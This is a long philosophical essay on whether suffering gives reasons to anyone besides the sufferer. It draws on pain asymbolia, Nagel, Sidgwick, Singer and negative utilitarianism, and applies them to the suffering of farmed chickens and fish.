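# Minimising suffering as a moral aim: whom suffering matters to, and what follows for farm animals

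## What suffering is, and what it means to say that it matters

Minimising suffering as a moral aim means trying to leave as little of it in the world as possible, whoever is suffering. Many people accept some version of this aim, and many of them extend it to animals. An old objection is that a creature's suffering matters only to that creature, so nobody else has a reason to reduce it. The example of a lame chicken is a good way to test this objection.

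Broilers, chickens raised for meat, often go lame, and giving them a painkiller is a simple way to test whether the lameness hurts. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (1999), birds that weren't lame crossed an obstacle course in about 11 seconds, with or without the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without it and 18 with it. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, Danbury and colleagues (2000) trained lame and non-lame broilers to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained carprofen, and then offered both together. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than non-lame birds did, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the proportion of drugged feed in what it ate.

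Suppose one of these birds is standing in a shed with a painful leg. The bird has a reason to end that pain, if birds can have reasons at all. The farmer and the worker who fills the feeders may have one too. It is much less obvious whether a stranger in another country, who will never see the bird or eat it, has one.

The answer concerns a very large number of animals. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), using records from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports that about 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered for food in 2024, most of them chickens. That total excludes fish because the FAO records them by weight. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) divided the tonnages by typical body weights and estimated that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019, with a range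 of 78 to 171 billion. Fishcount, the project Mood belongs to, has since estimated 133 billion for 2022.

### Pain that does not bother the person who has it

Grief, fear and loneliness are suffering without bodily pain. It is harder to say whether there can be pain without suffering. Philosophers who think there can usually point to pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition. The psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel, who named it, described a patient in 1928 who barely reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. The condition follows brain damage, often in or near the insula, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

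The philosopher David Bain describes these patients in *When Pain Isn't Painful*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. They say that they feel pain but that it does not bother them, and they do not wince, pull away or resent the doctor with the pin. Bain compares them with people who had a lobotomy, an operation once used as a last resort against chronic pain. Lobotomy patients also sometimes said that their pain no longer bothered them, but they reacted to a pinprick much as anyone would. Bain thinks the operation removed their worry about the pain but not its unpleasantness, whereas in asymbolia the unpleasantness itself is gone.

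The sensation of pain, its unpleasantness, and the distress that the unpleasantness tends to bring are three different things, though ordinary speech does not distinguish them. In a later paper, *Why Take Painkillers?* (2017), Bain uses the example of a rotten tooth. The damage is bad for the tooth's owner, and so are the anxiety and anger that follow the ache. Bain counts the unpleasantness of the ache as also bad for the owner in its own right.

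The clinical evidence on pain asymbolia comes from about 30 patients. Griffith and Kind (2024), in *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, argue that it does not show that these patients feel pain. Many of them had trouble with language, and some said outright that the pinprick did not hurt. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, concede that the reports are few and ambiguous, but reply that some patients with no language disorder did describe what they felt as pain. They add that a similar state is far more common among people on morphine, who often report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Duval and Klein admit that these people are heavily drugged when they report this. The distinction between a sensation and its unpleasantness therefore has some support even if asymbolia turns out to be something else. Because of this distinction, an injury, or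 even a sensation of injury, does not by itself show that an animal is suffering.

The broilers' self-dosing is therefore more telling than their limp. Asymbolic patients do nothing to get away from the pin, whereas the lame birds, given the chance, ate more of the food containing a painkiller. A sceptic could reply that they had merely learned to link the food's colour with easier walking. In *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013) used a test that did not depend on food. They taught 35 hens with a broken keel (the ridge of the breastbone) and 12 hens without fractures to associate a place, identified by its colour and position, with an injection of either an opioid painkiller or salt water. They concluded that the drug put the injured hens in a positive state. None of this proves that a hen minds her fracture as a person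 would, but it is the kind of evidence we would expect if she did.

### Three theories of suffering

Brady (2025), in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, adopts Brent Kious's division of theories of suffering into value-based, feeling-based and objective ones. Value-based theories tie suffering to what the sufferer cares about. In the best known, Eric Cassell's, suffering is severe distress at events that threaten the "intactness of a person". Feeling-based theories equate suffering with feeling bad; for Jamie Mayerfeld, it is a disagreeable overall state of feeling. On objective theories, a creature suffers, even if it feels nothing, when its life goes badly by some outside standard, for instance when it fails to flourish or, in Jennifer Corns's version, when something significantly disrupts its agency.

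These theories have very different implications for the lame broiler. On Cassell's account it almost certainly does not suffer, since a chicken has no conception of itself as a person whom events could threaten. On Mayerfeld's account, whether it suffers depends on how it feels overall. An objective theorist could say that it suffers because it cannot walk properly, but would then have to say the same even if it felt nothing in its leg.

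Brady rejects the feeling-based theories because introspection turns up no single feeling common to everything that counts as suffering. He uses grief to argue against the objective theories. If suffering is a failure to function or flourish, then it can never be part of functioning well. Yet grief at a death is as clear a case of suffering as any, and most people would think less of someone who did not grieve. Brady grants that grief gets in the way of other goods, such as enjoyment and a career, but he still counts it as part of a flourishing life. He also disagrees with Corns about remorse, which Corns regards as a disruption of agency, though sometimes an appropriate one, until the wrongdoer has put things right. Brady answers that remorse promotes agency because it moves people to apologise and make amends. His argument works well against the claim that suffering is nothing but disruption.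 It is weaker against the more modest observation that English uses the word in two ways, since a football team can suffer a defeat and a coastline can suffer erosion.

The experiential use of "suffering" is the relevant one for asking whom suffering matters to, because a coastline can't mind what happens to it. From here on, "suffering" means an unpleasant experience that the creature having it minds, and a "sentient" creature is one that can have experiences that feel good or bad. This definition of suffering is close to Brady's, which combines an unpleasant feeling with a present desire that the feeling stop. It covers hunger, fear and boredom as well as aching legs.

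Brady uses a dilemma to answer the objection that the definition excludes animals. The objection is that minding an experience requires attitudes about one's own mental states, which a chicken is not sophisticated enough to have. Brady replies that if an animal cannot have desires about its own states, it cannot want to be warm, because warmth in the relevant sense means how the animal feels. If it can want to be warm, there is no obvious reason why it cannot want an unpleasant feeling to end. A critic could say that the bird wants only the heat lamp and has no desire about its feelings, but would then need to explain why the birds chose carprofen, which offered them nothing except a change in their own condition.

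### "It matters only to the one who suffers"

The statement that suffering matters only to the sufferer can mean three things. It can be a claim about experience, that only the sufferer feels the suffering and minds it. It can be a claim about value, that the suffering is bad only in that it makes the sufferer's life go worse. Or it can be a claim about reasons, that only the sufferer has a reason to do anything about it. Much of the statement's appeal comes from confusing these claims, so that people accept the one about experience and come away believing the one about reasons.

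The claim about experience, that only the bird feels the pain in its leg, is nearly a truism. It is only nearly one because a worker in the shed may hate to watch the bird limp and in that sense mind it too, but she feels her own distress rather than the bird's pain.

Suppose that she has no such feeling, but has promised the farmer to put carprofen in the feed of lame birds. Only the bird feels the pain, but the worker's promise still gives her a reason to end it. So the claim about experience can be true even if the claim about reasons is false.

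A defender of the slogan will reply that the worker's reason comes from her promise, and that he meant the pain *itself* gives a reason only to the person in pain. That is a better claim, but it does not follow from the truism either. A man who learns on Monday that his tooth will start to hurt on Friday feels nothing yet, but the coming pain already gives him a reason to ring the dentist. Someone who is not feeling a pain can therefore have a reason that comes from it. The defender may answer that the pain will still be the man's own, and perhaps that is what counts. But the argument then rests on a new premise, that all of a person's basic reasons come from that person's own good. This is rational egoism, a substantial philosophical view that needs its own defence, and the privacy of pain does not provide one.

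### Whose reason, and bad for whom

Philosophers describe the dispute about reasons with two terms that Derek Parfit introduced in 1984. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, while an agent-neutral reason does not, so it is a reason for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call. If I have reason to ring a friend because the call would make *someone* happy, my reason is agent-neutral, and I would have as much reason to ring a stranger whom the call would please equally. If I have reason to ring because the call would make *my friend* happy, my reason is agent-relative.

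Thomas Nagel, who drew the distinction before it had these names, gave it a logical form. Adapted to pain, the two principles look like this:

- Agent-neutral: for every person *p* and every act *A*, if *A* will end someone's pain, then *p* has a reason to do *A*.
- Agent-relative: for every person *p* and every act *A*, if *A* will end *p*'s pain, then *p* has a reason to do *A*.

A principle is agent-relative if the letter *p* appears in the condition after "if", and agent-neutral otherwise. Both principles apply to everybody, but the agent-relative one gives each person a reason to end only their own pain, so it gives nobody a reason to help the chicken. Agent-relative reasons are not always selfish. My children's needs and my promises give me reasons of this kind, and the worker's reason to keep her promise is another example. Egoism is an agent-relative theory, while utilitarianism in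 its standard form, on which one should promote welfare no matter whose it is, is agent-neutral. Reasons of either kind can be strong or weak. A person could have an agent-neutral reason to relieve a distant chicken's pain that was outweighed by almost anything else they had to do that day.

A similar distinction applies to value. Something is bad for someone if it makes that individual's life go worse, and it is impersonally bad if it is bad without reference to any particular person or point of view. In one of Bain's cases, Stan, who is content and minutes away from a painless death, is walking barefoot on a beach to watch the sunset. In one version, he treads on a stone, feels a sharp pain, looks down and misses the last of the sunset. In the other, a rustle in the bushes distracts him and he misses it too. Neither event injures or upsets him. Bain judges that the version with the stone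 is slightly worse for Stan, and since everything else is equal, the unpleasantness of the pain must be what makes it worse. This seems right, but it leaves open whether that version is also impersonally worse.

In his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel considers whether pain is not bad at all, bad only for whoever has it, or bad "period". He believes it is bad period, by which he means just that anyone able to look at the world objectively has reason to want the pain to stop. He grants that the evidence falls short of proof, because the fact that everyone with a burn wants to be rid of it does not entail that burns are impersonally bad. Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, argues that the awfulness of a pain gives everyone a reason only if there are grounds for thinking that the awfulness is agent-neutral, and that Nagel provides none. So neither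 the privacy of pain nor its awfulness shows, without further argument, whether anyone besides the sufferer has a reason to end it.

As Nagel uses the terms, the claim about value and the claim about reasons are either both true or both false. If pain is bad only for the creature that feels it, then only that creature has a reason that comes from the pain. But someone could accept that everything bad is bad for some creature and still think that what is bad for one creature can give reasons to the rest.

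### Four positions

Nagel holds that suffering is bad whoever has it, so everyone has some reason to want the lame bird's pain to stop. Defenders of suffering-focused views hold that reducing suffering takes priority over promoting happiness or other goods. Rational egoists hold that each individual has basic reason to promote only their own good, so the bird's pain gives no one else a reason to end it unless doing so would also benefit them. One can also hold that everything good or bad is good or bad for some creature, but can still give others reasons to act. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard points towards this view when she argues that values are intersubjective and depend on the structure of personal relations.

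## The view that suffering is bad whoever has it

Nagel argues for this view by asking what reasons for action people have when we look at them from a standpoint detached from any particular person's values. He begins with simple sensory pains, such as burns and headaches, because people dislike these without choosing to or needing a further reason. He sets out the possible answers and asks which is the most reasonable given everything else we are fairly sure of, rather than expecting logic to settle the matter.

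### Nagel's argument

Nagel considers three views of pain and finds the view that it is not bad at all the least plausible, since anyone who held it could not even say that a person had a reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. The philosopher Stuart Rachels argues against this view from experience in *Hedonic Value*. He thinks severe pain gives the person who has it evidence that it is bad in some way. Nobody else can feel that pain or share that evidence, but anyone who has been in severe pain has had evidence of their own. Rachels accepts that this does not settle whether the pain is bad impersonally or only for the sufferer.

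If pain is bad only for whoever has it, a woman with a headache has a reason to take an aspirin, but from a detached standpoint there is no reason for her to have one, because it doesn't matter impersonally whether she gets it. Nagel finds it very peculiar that everyone with a headache would then have a reason to pursue something that is worth nothing from that standpoint.

Nagel does not always find it peculiar that one person has a strong reason to do something while others have little reason to care. Someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a strong reason to practise, although other people have very little reason to care whether she does. For Nagel, an ambition like this has value for the pianist because she has taken it up, and other people can understand her reasons without sharing them. The wish to be rid of a headache comes with the headache rather than being taken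 up, and other people can see that the headache is bad whatever their own values are. The aspirin example is therefore persuasive only if pain differs from an ambition in this way, and it will not persuade a reader who thinks of pain relief as one more thing that people happen to want.

Nagel then imagines a man in hospital with severe burns, lying next to another burned man who is groaning. The first man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain gives the neighbour one. But he asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel calls this question "crazy". He answers that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and its awfulness is the reason. Philosophers who look for a better answer usually try to show that helping would serve the man's existing desires and interests.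 Nagel thinks this gets the case wrong even when it reaches the right conclusion. Carlson objects to Nagel's step from the pain's awfulness to the claim that everyone has a reason to want it relieved.

Nagel thinks the man's question wrongly assumes that nothing can be impersonally bad until someone has proved that such badness is possible. He argues that we can already conceive of pain as impersonally bad, and that once we do, it is natural to think of a burn that way. Anyone who denies it therefore has to give a reason, and Nagel can think of only two that would be good enough. One would be an account of a cosmic order in which pain was essential, and so good or at least neutral. He sets this aside because nobody has solved the problem of evil, the puzzle of why a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering. The other would be a proof that there are no agent-neutral values. He thinks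 nobody has one, and that failing to prove such values exist doesn't disprove them.

Nagel thinks that in ethics, as in the rest of our thinking, we go by what we find most plausible, which may claim more than the evidence requires. He therefore rejects the sceptical argument that, when both principles fit the evidence, we should accept the agent-relative one because it is more modest.

Nagel uses what he calls the "objective self" to explain how a pain that has nothing to do with my interests could give me a reason. People see the world from their own position in it, but they also form a picture of the world that includes themselves as one person among others. They can't help asking whether anything in that picture is worth wanting, whichever of those people they happen to be. Nagel grants that this detached view tempts people to think nothing matters, but he points out that it can use evidence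 from inside the world, including how a burn seems to someone who has one.

### How much Nagel claims

Nagel finds it self-evident that pain is bad whoever has it, and admits that this is a handicap because he has nothing more certain to argue from. He claims only that denying it is unreasonable. David Hume described a man who would rather the whole world were destroyed than have his finger scratched. Nagel thinks such a man is unreasonable, though he need not contradict himself or be wrong about any fact. An egoist can therefore reject the argument without being inconsistent.

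Unlike hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, Nagel believes that people's freedom and opportunities matter impersonally too. He also believes that people may pursue their own aims to some extent at the expense of others, so the pianist need not give up her practice whenever she could relieve pain somewhere.

Nagel also considers limits on what people may do to reduce suffering. In one of his examples, your friends are badly hurt in a car crash on a lonely road. The only person nearby with a car is a frightened old woman who has locked herself in her bathroom, but she might tell you where the keys are if you twisted her grandchild's arm outside the door. Twisting the child's arm would be a much smaller evil than failing to get your friends to a hospital, yet most people would hesitate. He takes this hesitation as a sign that there is a special reason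 not to mistreat someone, though he is not certain that such reasons are genuine.

Nagel's view can be demanding when pain is the only thing at stake. If you and a stranger are both injured, you have one dose of painkiller, and the stranger's pain is much worse than yours, Nagel thinks you should give the stranger the dose.

### From people to animals

The argument does not depend on the burned patients being human. The objective self belongs to the person who has a reason to help. The patient in the next bed only has to be in pain, as a bird can be. The contrast between headaches and ambitions also makes the case for animals a little simpler because, as far as anyone knows, a chicken has no projects like the pianist's. It wants food, warmth and relief from pain without having decided to want them. In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel (2012) explicitly extends the argument to other creatures. He says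 that if an act will make one of them suffer, that counts against the act, and that people can see this by generalising from the badness of their own suffering.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, had reached a similar conclusion by comparing many lives with a single one. A prudent person cares less about next year than about today only to the extent that next year is less certain. Sidgwick thought we form the idea of universal good by combining the goods of all individuals, as we combine the goods of different moments in one life. From what he called "the point of view ... of the Universe", one individual's good is no more important than another's. He added that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not merely at a part of it. He concluded that each of us should regard anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less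 able to know or achieve it.

An egoist could agree that, from the point of view of the universe, no one's good matters more than anyone else's, and still ask why he should take that point of view. Sidgwick answered that the principle requiring him to do so is as self-evident as an axiom of mathematics.

Sidgwick extended the principle to animals with very little further argument. If the aim is happiness in general, he wrote, it seems "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He conceded that comparing an animal's pains with ours is even harder than comparing one person's with another's. But he pointed out that everyone who thinks animals' pains count for something faces this difficulty, not just utilitarians.

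Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, made a different argument in 1789. He asked what could justify treating animals as though their torment did not matter. The French, he wrote, had already discovered that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor, and people might one day recognise that an animal's fur, tail or number of legs is no better a reason. He did not think a lack of reason or speech could justify it either, because a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. He thought the question to ask about animals was "Can they suffer?"

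Bentham argues that reason and speech cannot be what makes suffering count, because then a baby's suffering would not count either. One reply is that the baby will grow up to reason and talk. Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, answers that a fetus has the same potential, so anyone who gives this reply would have to oppose abortion. He adds that potential does not distinguish an animal from a human being with severe and irreversible brain damage.

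Harrison (2009), in *Do Animals Feel Pain?*, agrees that animals deserve moral concern if they suffer, but complains that people have treated Bentham's question as rhetorical. It needs an answer, which may vary from one kind of animal to another. The experiments with carprofen provide part of the answer for chickens. For fish, Singer, in *Animal Liberation Now*, describes experiments in which the biologist Victoria Braithwaite injected vinegar or bee venom into their lips. The fish breathed faster, rubbed their lips and ignored things in the tank they would normally have reacted to, sometimes for several hours. Painkillers such as morphine brought them back to normal sooner. Singer adds that there are about 33,000 species of fish, and that scientists have studied pain in only a few of them.

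Singer's argument about animals starts from the claim that all people are equal. People differ in strength, intelligence and kindness, so he takes equality to be a principle about how to treat them. His principle of equal consideration of interests is that we should give the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. A clever person's headache, for example, counts for no more than a dull person's. Singer argues that if intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, it is hard to see how it could entitle humans to use animals. The principle applies to every creature that can suffer or enjoy life, because only such creatures have interests. A mouse, unlike a stone, has an interest in not being kicked along the road, because it would suffer.

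Equal consideration need not mean equal treatment. A pig can't vote, so it has no use for a right to vote. Singer suggests that concern for children means teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may mean only leaving them with other pigs, with enough food and room to roam. The principle rules out "speciesism", giving less weight to an animal's interests simply because it belongs to another species. He cites research led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, in which people chose between helping a human and helping a chimpanzee. Even when told that the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 66% chose the human. The researchers concluded that speciesism, more than any belief about mental abilities, leads people to put humans first. This finding is about people's motives, and Singer grants that it does not refute the claim that the typical mental capacities of a species *ought* to make a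 difference.

The principle is most effective against people who already believe in human equality, because they need a reason to limit that belief to humans. Someone who thinks that others' pain gives them no reason to act has no such belief to extend to animals. Nagel argues against this view, so Singer's conclusion is more secure if Nagel is right.

### What makes pain bad

Nagel thinks that people want their pain to stop because it is bad. Many philosophers think the reverse, that pain is bad because the creature in pain dislikes it. Kahane sets out the dispute in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*. On a felt-quality theory, pain is bad because of how it feels, whether or not anyone dislikes it. On a dislike theory, the sensation is neutral in itself and becomes bad only when the creature dislikes it.

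Rachels defends the felt-quality view by appealing to introspection. When you twist your ankle, the unpleasantness seems to be part of the experience itself. He also asks why adding an attitude to a neutral sensation should produce something awful. Dislike theorists answer that nausea, migraine and a pinprick have no sensation in common, so dislike must be what they share. They also point to people who seem to feel pain without minding it, such as lobotomy patients. Derek Parfit mentioned drugs whose users report that their sensations are unchanged but that they no longer dislike them. Rachels replies that such drugs clearly do alter a person's state of mind, and that someone taking them may be a poor judge of what has changed.

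Rachels offers his own counterexample to the dislike theory. Someone blindfolds you, tells you to expect a red-hot poker on your back, then touches you with ice. You cry out and greatly dislike the experience until you notice the ice melting, though Rachels thinks it was never intensely unpleasant. If he is right, greatly disliking an experience doesn't make it intensely unpleasant. But a dislike theorist could reply that you disliked your own terror, which *was* intensely unpleasant.

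Kahane's solution is that the dislike is itself something we feel. A neutral sensation and the felt dislike of it form one experience, which is bad because of what it is like to have. He cites a patient with a brain lesion who reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and wanted to avoid it, but could not describe it further. A single patient is weak evidence. Even without this case, Kahane's view has the advantage of explaining why a sensation that nobody minds seems harmless without denying that suffering is bad because of how it feels.

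The felt-quality theory is the simplest for an animal that cannot reflect on its pain. The pain is bad if it feels bad, whether or not the animal has any opinion about it. Rachels says that infants and animals in severe pain have the same kind of evidence of its badness as adults do, but are not sophisticated enough to recognise it as evidence. A dislike theory faces the objection, which Brady answered, that minding an experience takes more sophistication than a chicken has. Rachels thinks that disliking cannot require anything so complicated, since kittens have unpleasant experiences. That will not persuade a sceptic who doubts that kittens have them, but Kahane's version avoids the problem because an animal can feel an aversion without judging anything. On all of these theories, except a dislike theory that requires the creature to think about its own experience, the lame broiler's pain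 is bad if it feels roughly the way the bird's behaviour suggests.

Being unable to reflect can also lessen suffering or make it worse. Bentham noted that animals lack our long anticipation of future misery. But a person in pain can sometimes take comfort from knowing it will soon end, and a calf probably can't.

The dislike theories also differ over how to remedy the badness of pain. Bain distinguishes two ways of explaining that badness by the desire that the pain stop. In the first, the desire makes the pain bad, so the remedy is to end the pain. In the second, the combination of the pain and the desire is bad, so removing the desire would be just as good. That implication seems odd for someone with toothache, but it matters for proposals to drug or breed animals so that they no longer mind what happens to them.

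### What the view asks of people towards farm animals

If suffering is bad whoever has it, anyone who helps cause a broiler chicken's pain by running a farm, setting its standards or buying its birds has a reason to choose differently. That reason is stronger when the pain is worse and when they can do more about it, but other reasons can outweigh it.

Singer thinks that animals' interest in not suffering usually outweighs our interest in eating them. He argues that people in industrialised societies eat meat because they like the taste, since soya beans and other plant foods could supply the protein more efficiently. He concludes that farms that keep animals in cramped conditions all their lives sacrifice the animals' most important interests to a trivial one of ours, and that each of us ought to stop supporting them. This conclusion depends on facts about diet and farming as well as on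 the principle of equal consideration, so it is weaker where people have little else to eat or where the animals live well. Bentham cared just as much about animals' suffering but saw nothing wrong with eating them, because he thought that being dead made them no worse off.

The view does not require everyone to devote their time to caring for farm animals. Sidgwick thought that, in practice, most people do more good by concentrating on a limited number of people, mainly those close to them. Nagel suggests leaving much of the work of promoting impersonal values to institutions such as the state, so that people can get on with their own lives. For farm animals, that would mean supporting laws on how farmers may keep them. According to Singer, campaigners in a few American states have used referendums to outlaw cages and stalls too small for an animal to turn around in, but such confinement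 is still the norm in the states with the most pigs and laying hens.

Nagel's case of the single dose of painkiller is harder if a hen replaces the stranger. If her pain is much worse than yours, equal consideration implies that you should give her the dose. Sidgwick would let you take into account that you are less certain what she feels. That might justify keeping the dose when her pain seems only slightly worse than yours, but it would not justify ignoring her pain.

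Animals' pleasure also matters on this view. Nagel thinks that pleasure is impersonally good, just as pain is impersonally bad, so giving hens more room to roam does some good if they enjoy it, even if it relieves no pain. Sidgwick's utilitarian goes further and treats equal amounts of pleasure and pain as cancelling out. Enough good days could then make up for the pain of a hen's broken keel bone, which many people who put suffering first would deny.

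## The view that reducing suffering comes first

Someone can agree with Nagel that suffering is bad whoever has it and still reject Sidgwick's idea that an equal amount of pleasure cancels it out. The philosopher of science Karl Popper did so in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, but that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. In his view, "all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering or pain".

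Popper also thought that one man's pleasure cannot outweigh another man's pain. A woman who puts up with the dentist's drill gets the sound teeth herself, but a hen with an untreated broken keel bone gets nothing from other hens' enjoyment. The same objection would apply if the farmer took away one of the hen's pleasures to please the others, so it is an objection to trading one individual's good for another's, whether or not anyone suffers. Putting suffering first requires Popper's claim about urgency or something like it.

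### Three formulas and one choice

Views that put suffering first differ over how much happiness counts. Let *H* be the total happiness in an outcome and *S* the total suffering, and assume for now that we can add up both across animals. On the total view, the value of an outcome is *H* − *S*. The main alternatives are:

- Strict negative utilitarianism: the value is −*S*, so happiness counts only if it prevents suffering.
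- The weighted view: the value is *H* − *kS*, where *k* is some number greater than 1.
- The lexical threshold view: there is a depth of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh. In a simple version, any outcome in which someone suffers that deeply is worse than any outcome in which nobody does, and *H* − *S* ranks the rest.

Suppose a farmer can keep 40 hens in two ways. On an outdoor range, the hens have 100 units of happiness in total, and each suffers 1 unit from the cold and rain. In a shed, they have 30 units of happiness in total and 39 of them do not suffer, but the other birds peck one hen so badly that she suffers 10 units. Let *k* be 3 and let the threshold for a single hen's suffering be 8 units.

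| View | Range | Shed | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 − 40 = 60 | 30 − 10 = 20 | Range |
| Strict negative | −40 | −10 | Shed |
| Weighted, *k* = 3 | 100 − 120 = −20 | 30 − 30 = 0 | Shed |
| Lexical threshold | No hen past 8 | One hen past 8 | Range |

The weighted view favours the shed only if *k* is more than about 2.3. If the hens in the shed had 1,000 units of happiness instead of 30, the total view would switch to favouring the shed, but the lexical threshold view would still favour the range, however happy the other 39 hens were. An empty farm scores 0 on the strict formula, which makes it better than either the shed or the range.

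In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord describes a further version, lexical negative utilitarianism, in which happiness matters only when choosing between outcomes with equal suffering. He adds that he knows of no mainstream philosopher who has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) replied by naming several who had held something close to it, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Clark Wolf, who argued that decisions about population should aim to minimise suffering and deprivation. Even among people who put suffering first, strict minimisers are a minority. Gloor writes in *The case for suffering-focused ethics* (2016) that most such views are pluralistic and hold that other things matter too.

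### Why suffering might come first

The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that satisfying a preference does no good beyond preventing its frustration. If I give you a pill that makes you crave a glass of water, then hand you the water, I have not improved your life. Fehige concluded that we have "obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". His view, antifrustrationism, leads to something like the strict formula, with frustrated preferences in place of suffering. It also implies that a long and happy life containing one small disappointment is worse than no life at all, which is hard to accept.

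Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, reaches a similar position from a Buddhist idea about experience. On this account, a moment is as good as it can be for someone if she has no craving to change anything about it. A hen dozing in the sun is then no worse off than one having a wonderful time in a dust bath, unless she feels a need for something more. Gloor accepts that tranquilism will seem counterintuitive to some people, and offers it as an account of well-being that could form part of a larger moral theory. Tranquilism does explain why we don't see a contented person's lack of excitement as a problem to solve. But one can accept that and still think, as Nagel does, that pleasure is good when it comes.

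Jamie Mayerfeld, whose feeling-based theory of suffering Brady discussed, gives happiness some weight of its own. *Compassionate Principlism*, a paper on medical ethics, describes his "moral asymmetry" as the claim that reducing suffering matters more morally than increasing happiness. He bases part of his case on a thought experiment by William James that resembles Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*. Omelas is a city whose perfect contentment depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. Most citizens come to terms with this, but a few leave and never return.

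Many readers sympathise with those who leave. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks this is because the citizens are using the child, which would be wrong even if the city's happiness outweighed her misery. He points out that leaving does nothing for the child. When he imagines instead that she lives in a distant country, and that people could rescue her only by destroying the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify leaving her to suffer. Mayerfeld says his own reaction stays the same after a change of this kind, so the thought experiment can't settle their disagreement.

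Magnus Vinding defends the lexical threshold view in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*. He relies mainly on the difference in kind between mild discomfort and intense suffering. He also doubts that happiness can make up for someone else's agony if nobody would have missed that happiness. In his *Comments on Mogensen's “The weight of suffering”*, he adds that the suffering of the child in Omelas is mild compared with the worst suffering, so a threshold could be set at suffering far worse than hers.

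### What people say when asked

These arguments depend heavily on intuitions, and Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested whether other people share them. They asked Americans recruited online to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for this world to exist than not. The average answer among the 474 people in the analysis was about 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants who instead had to divide up the time within each person's life gave much the same average answer.

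Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so in a second study, with 356 people, the researchers used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with very mild unhappiness at −1 and very mild happiness at +1. Participants wanted 72% of people to be happy when both happiness and suffering were extreme, and 65% when both were mild. On the weighted view, these answers correspond to *k* values of about 2.6 and 1.8.

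Results from the other two groups cast doubt on whether participants were using the scale. If extremely happy people live alongside mildly unhappy ones, the total view requires only about 1% to be happy, because each happy person makes up for 100 unhappy ones. Participants asked for 62%. If mildly happy people live alongside extremely unhappy ones, the total view requires about 99%, and participants asked for 82%. They asked for a far higher share of happy people than the total view requires in the first case and a lower share in the second, so the values of *k* may mean very little.

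The economist David Reinstein summarised two reviews of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. One reviewer objected that an average of very different moral views may not be anybody's view. The other, Stijn Bruers, suspected that the wording had produced the asymmetry. People who want a clear majority of happy lives before calling a world good might also want a clear majority of unhappy lives before calling it bad. The wording does seem to matter. In a pilot with 172 people, the researchers described a button that would create a new world with 10 people who generally suffer, and asked how many generally happy people that world would also need before participants would push the button. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each one who suffers.

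### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen derives a lexical threshold from premises that do not mention one. He compares populations of whole lives and uses two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Adding happy lives to a population always makes it worse if enough lives not worth living come with them, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

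He also makes three assumptions about comparing populations. First, of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. Second, if A is at least as good as B, which is at least as good as C, then A must also be at least as good as C. Third, people a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better.

The first premise is that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The first step is to show that the same is true of a single tortured life. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than, say, a thousand slightly bad lives. We could then exchange the tortured lives one at a time and conclude that ten billion of them are no worse than ten trillion slightly bad lives, which contradicts the premise. The same argument works for any number in place of a thousand.

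Now take the existing population *X* and add any number of happy lives, *Y*. By the second premise, some number *n* of slightly bad lives would make the whole addition a change for the worse. Replacing those *n* lives with one tortured life makes it worse still. With ">" for "is better than", the ranking is:

*X* > *X* + *Y* + *n* slightly bad lives > *X* + *Y* + one tortured life

It is therefore better to add nobody than to add even one tortured life, however many happy lives would come with it.

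Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion. He thinks its biggest problem is that it seems to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable, since someone in the future will almost certainly live a tortured life. A defender could set the threshold for a tortured life so low that we might doubt anyone will ever live one. Mogensen adds that a ranking of populations doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do. Vinding replies that the conclusion leaves open how a tortured life compares with other evils, such as murder, so someone who accepts it can still think that killing everyone would be worse. He also suggests that humanity might reduce extreme suffering overall, for example among wild animals.

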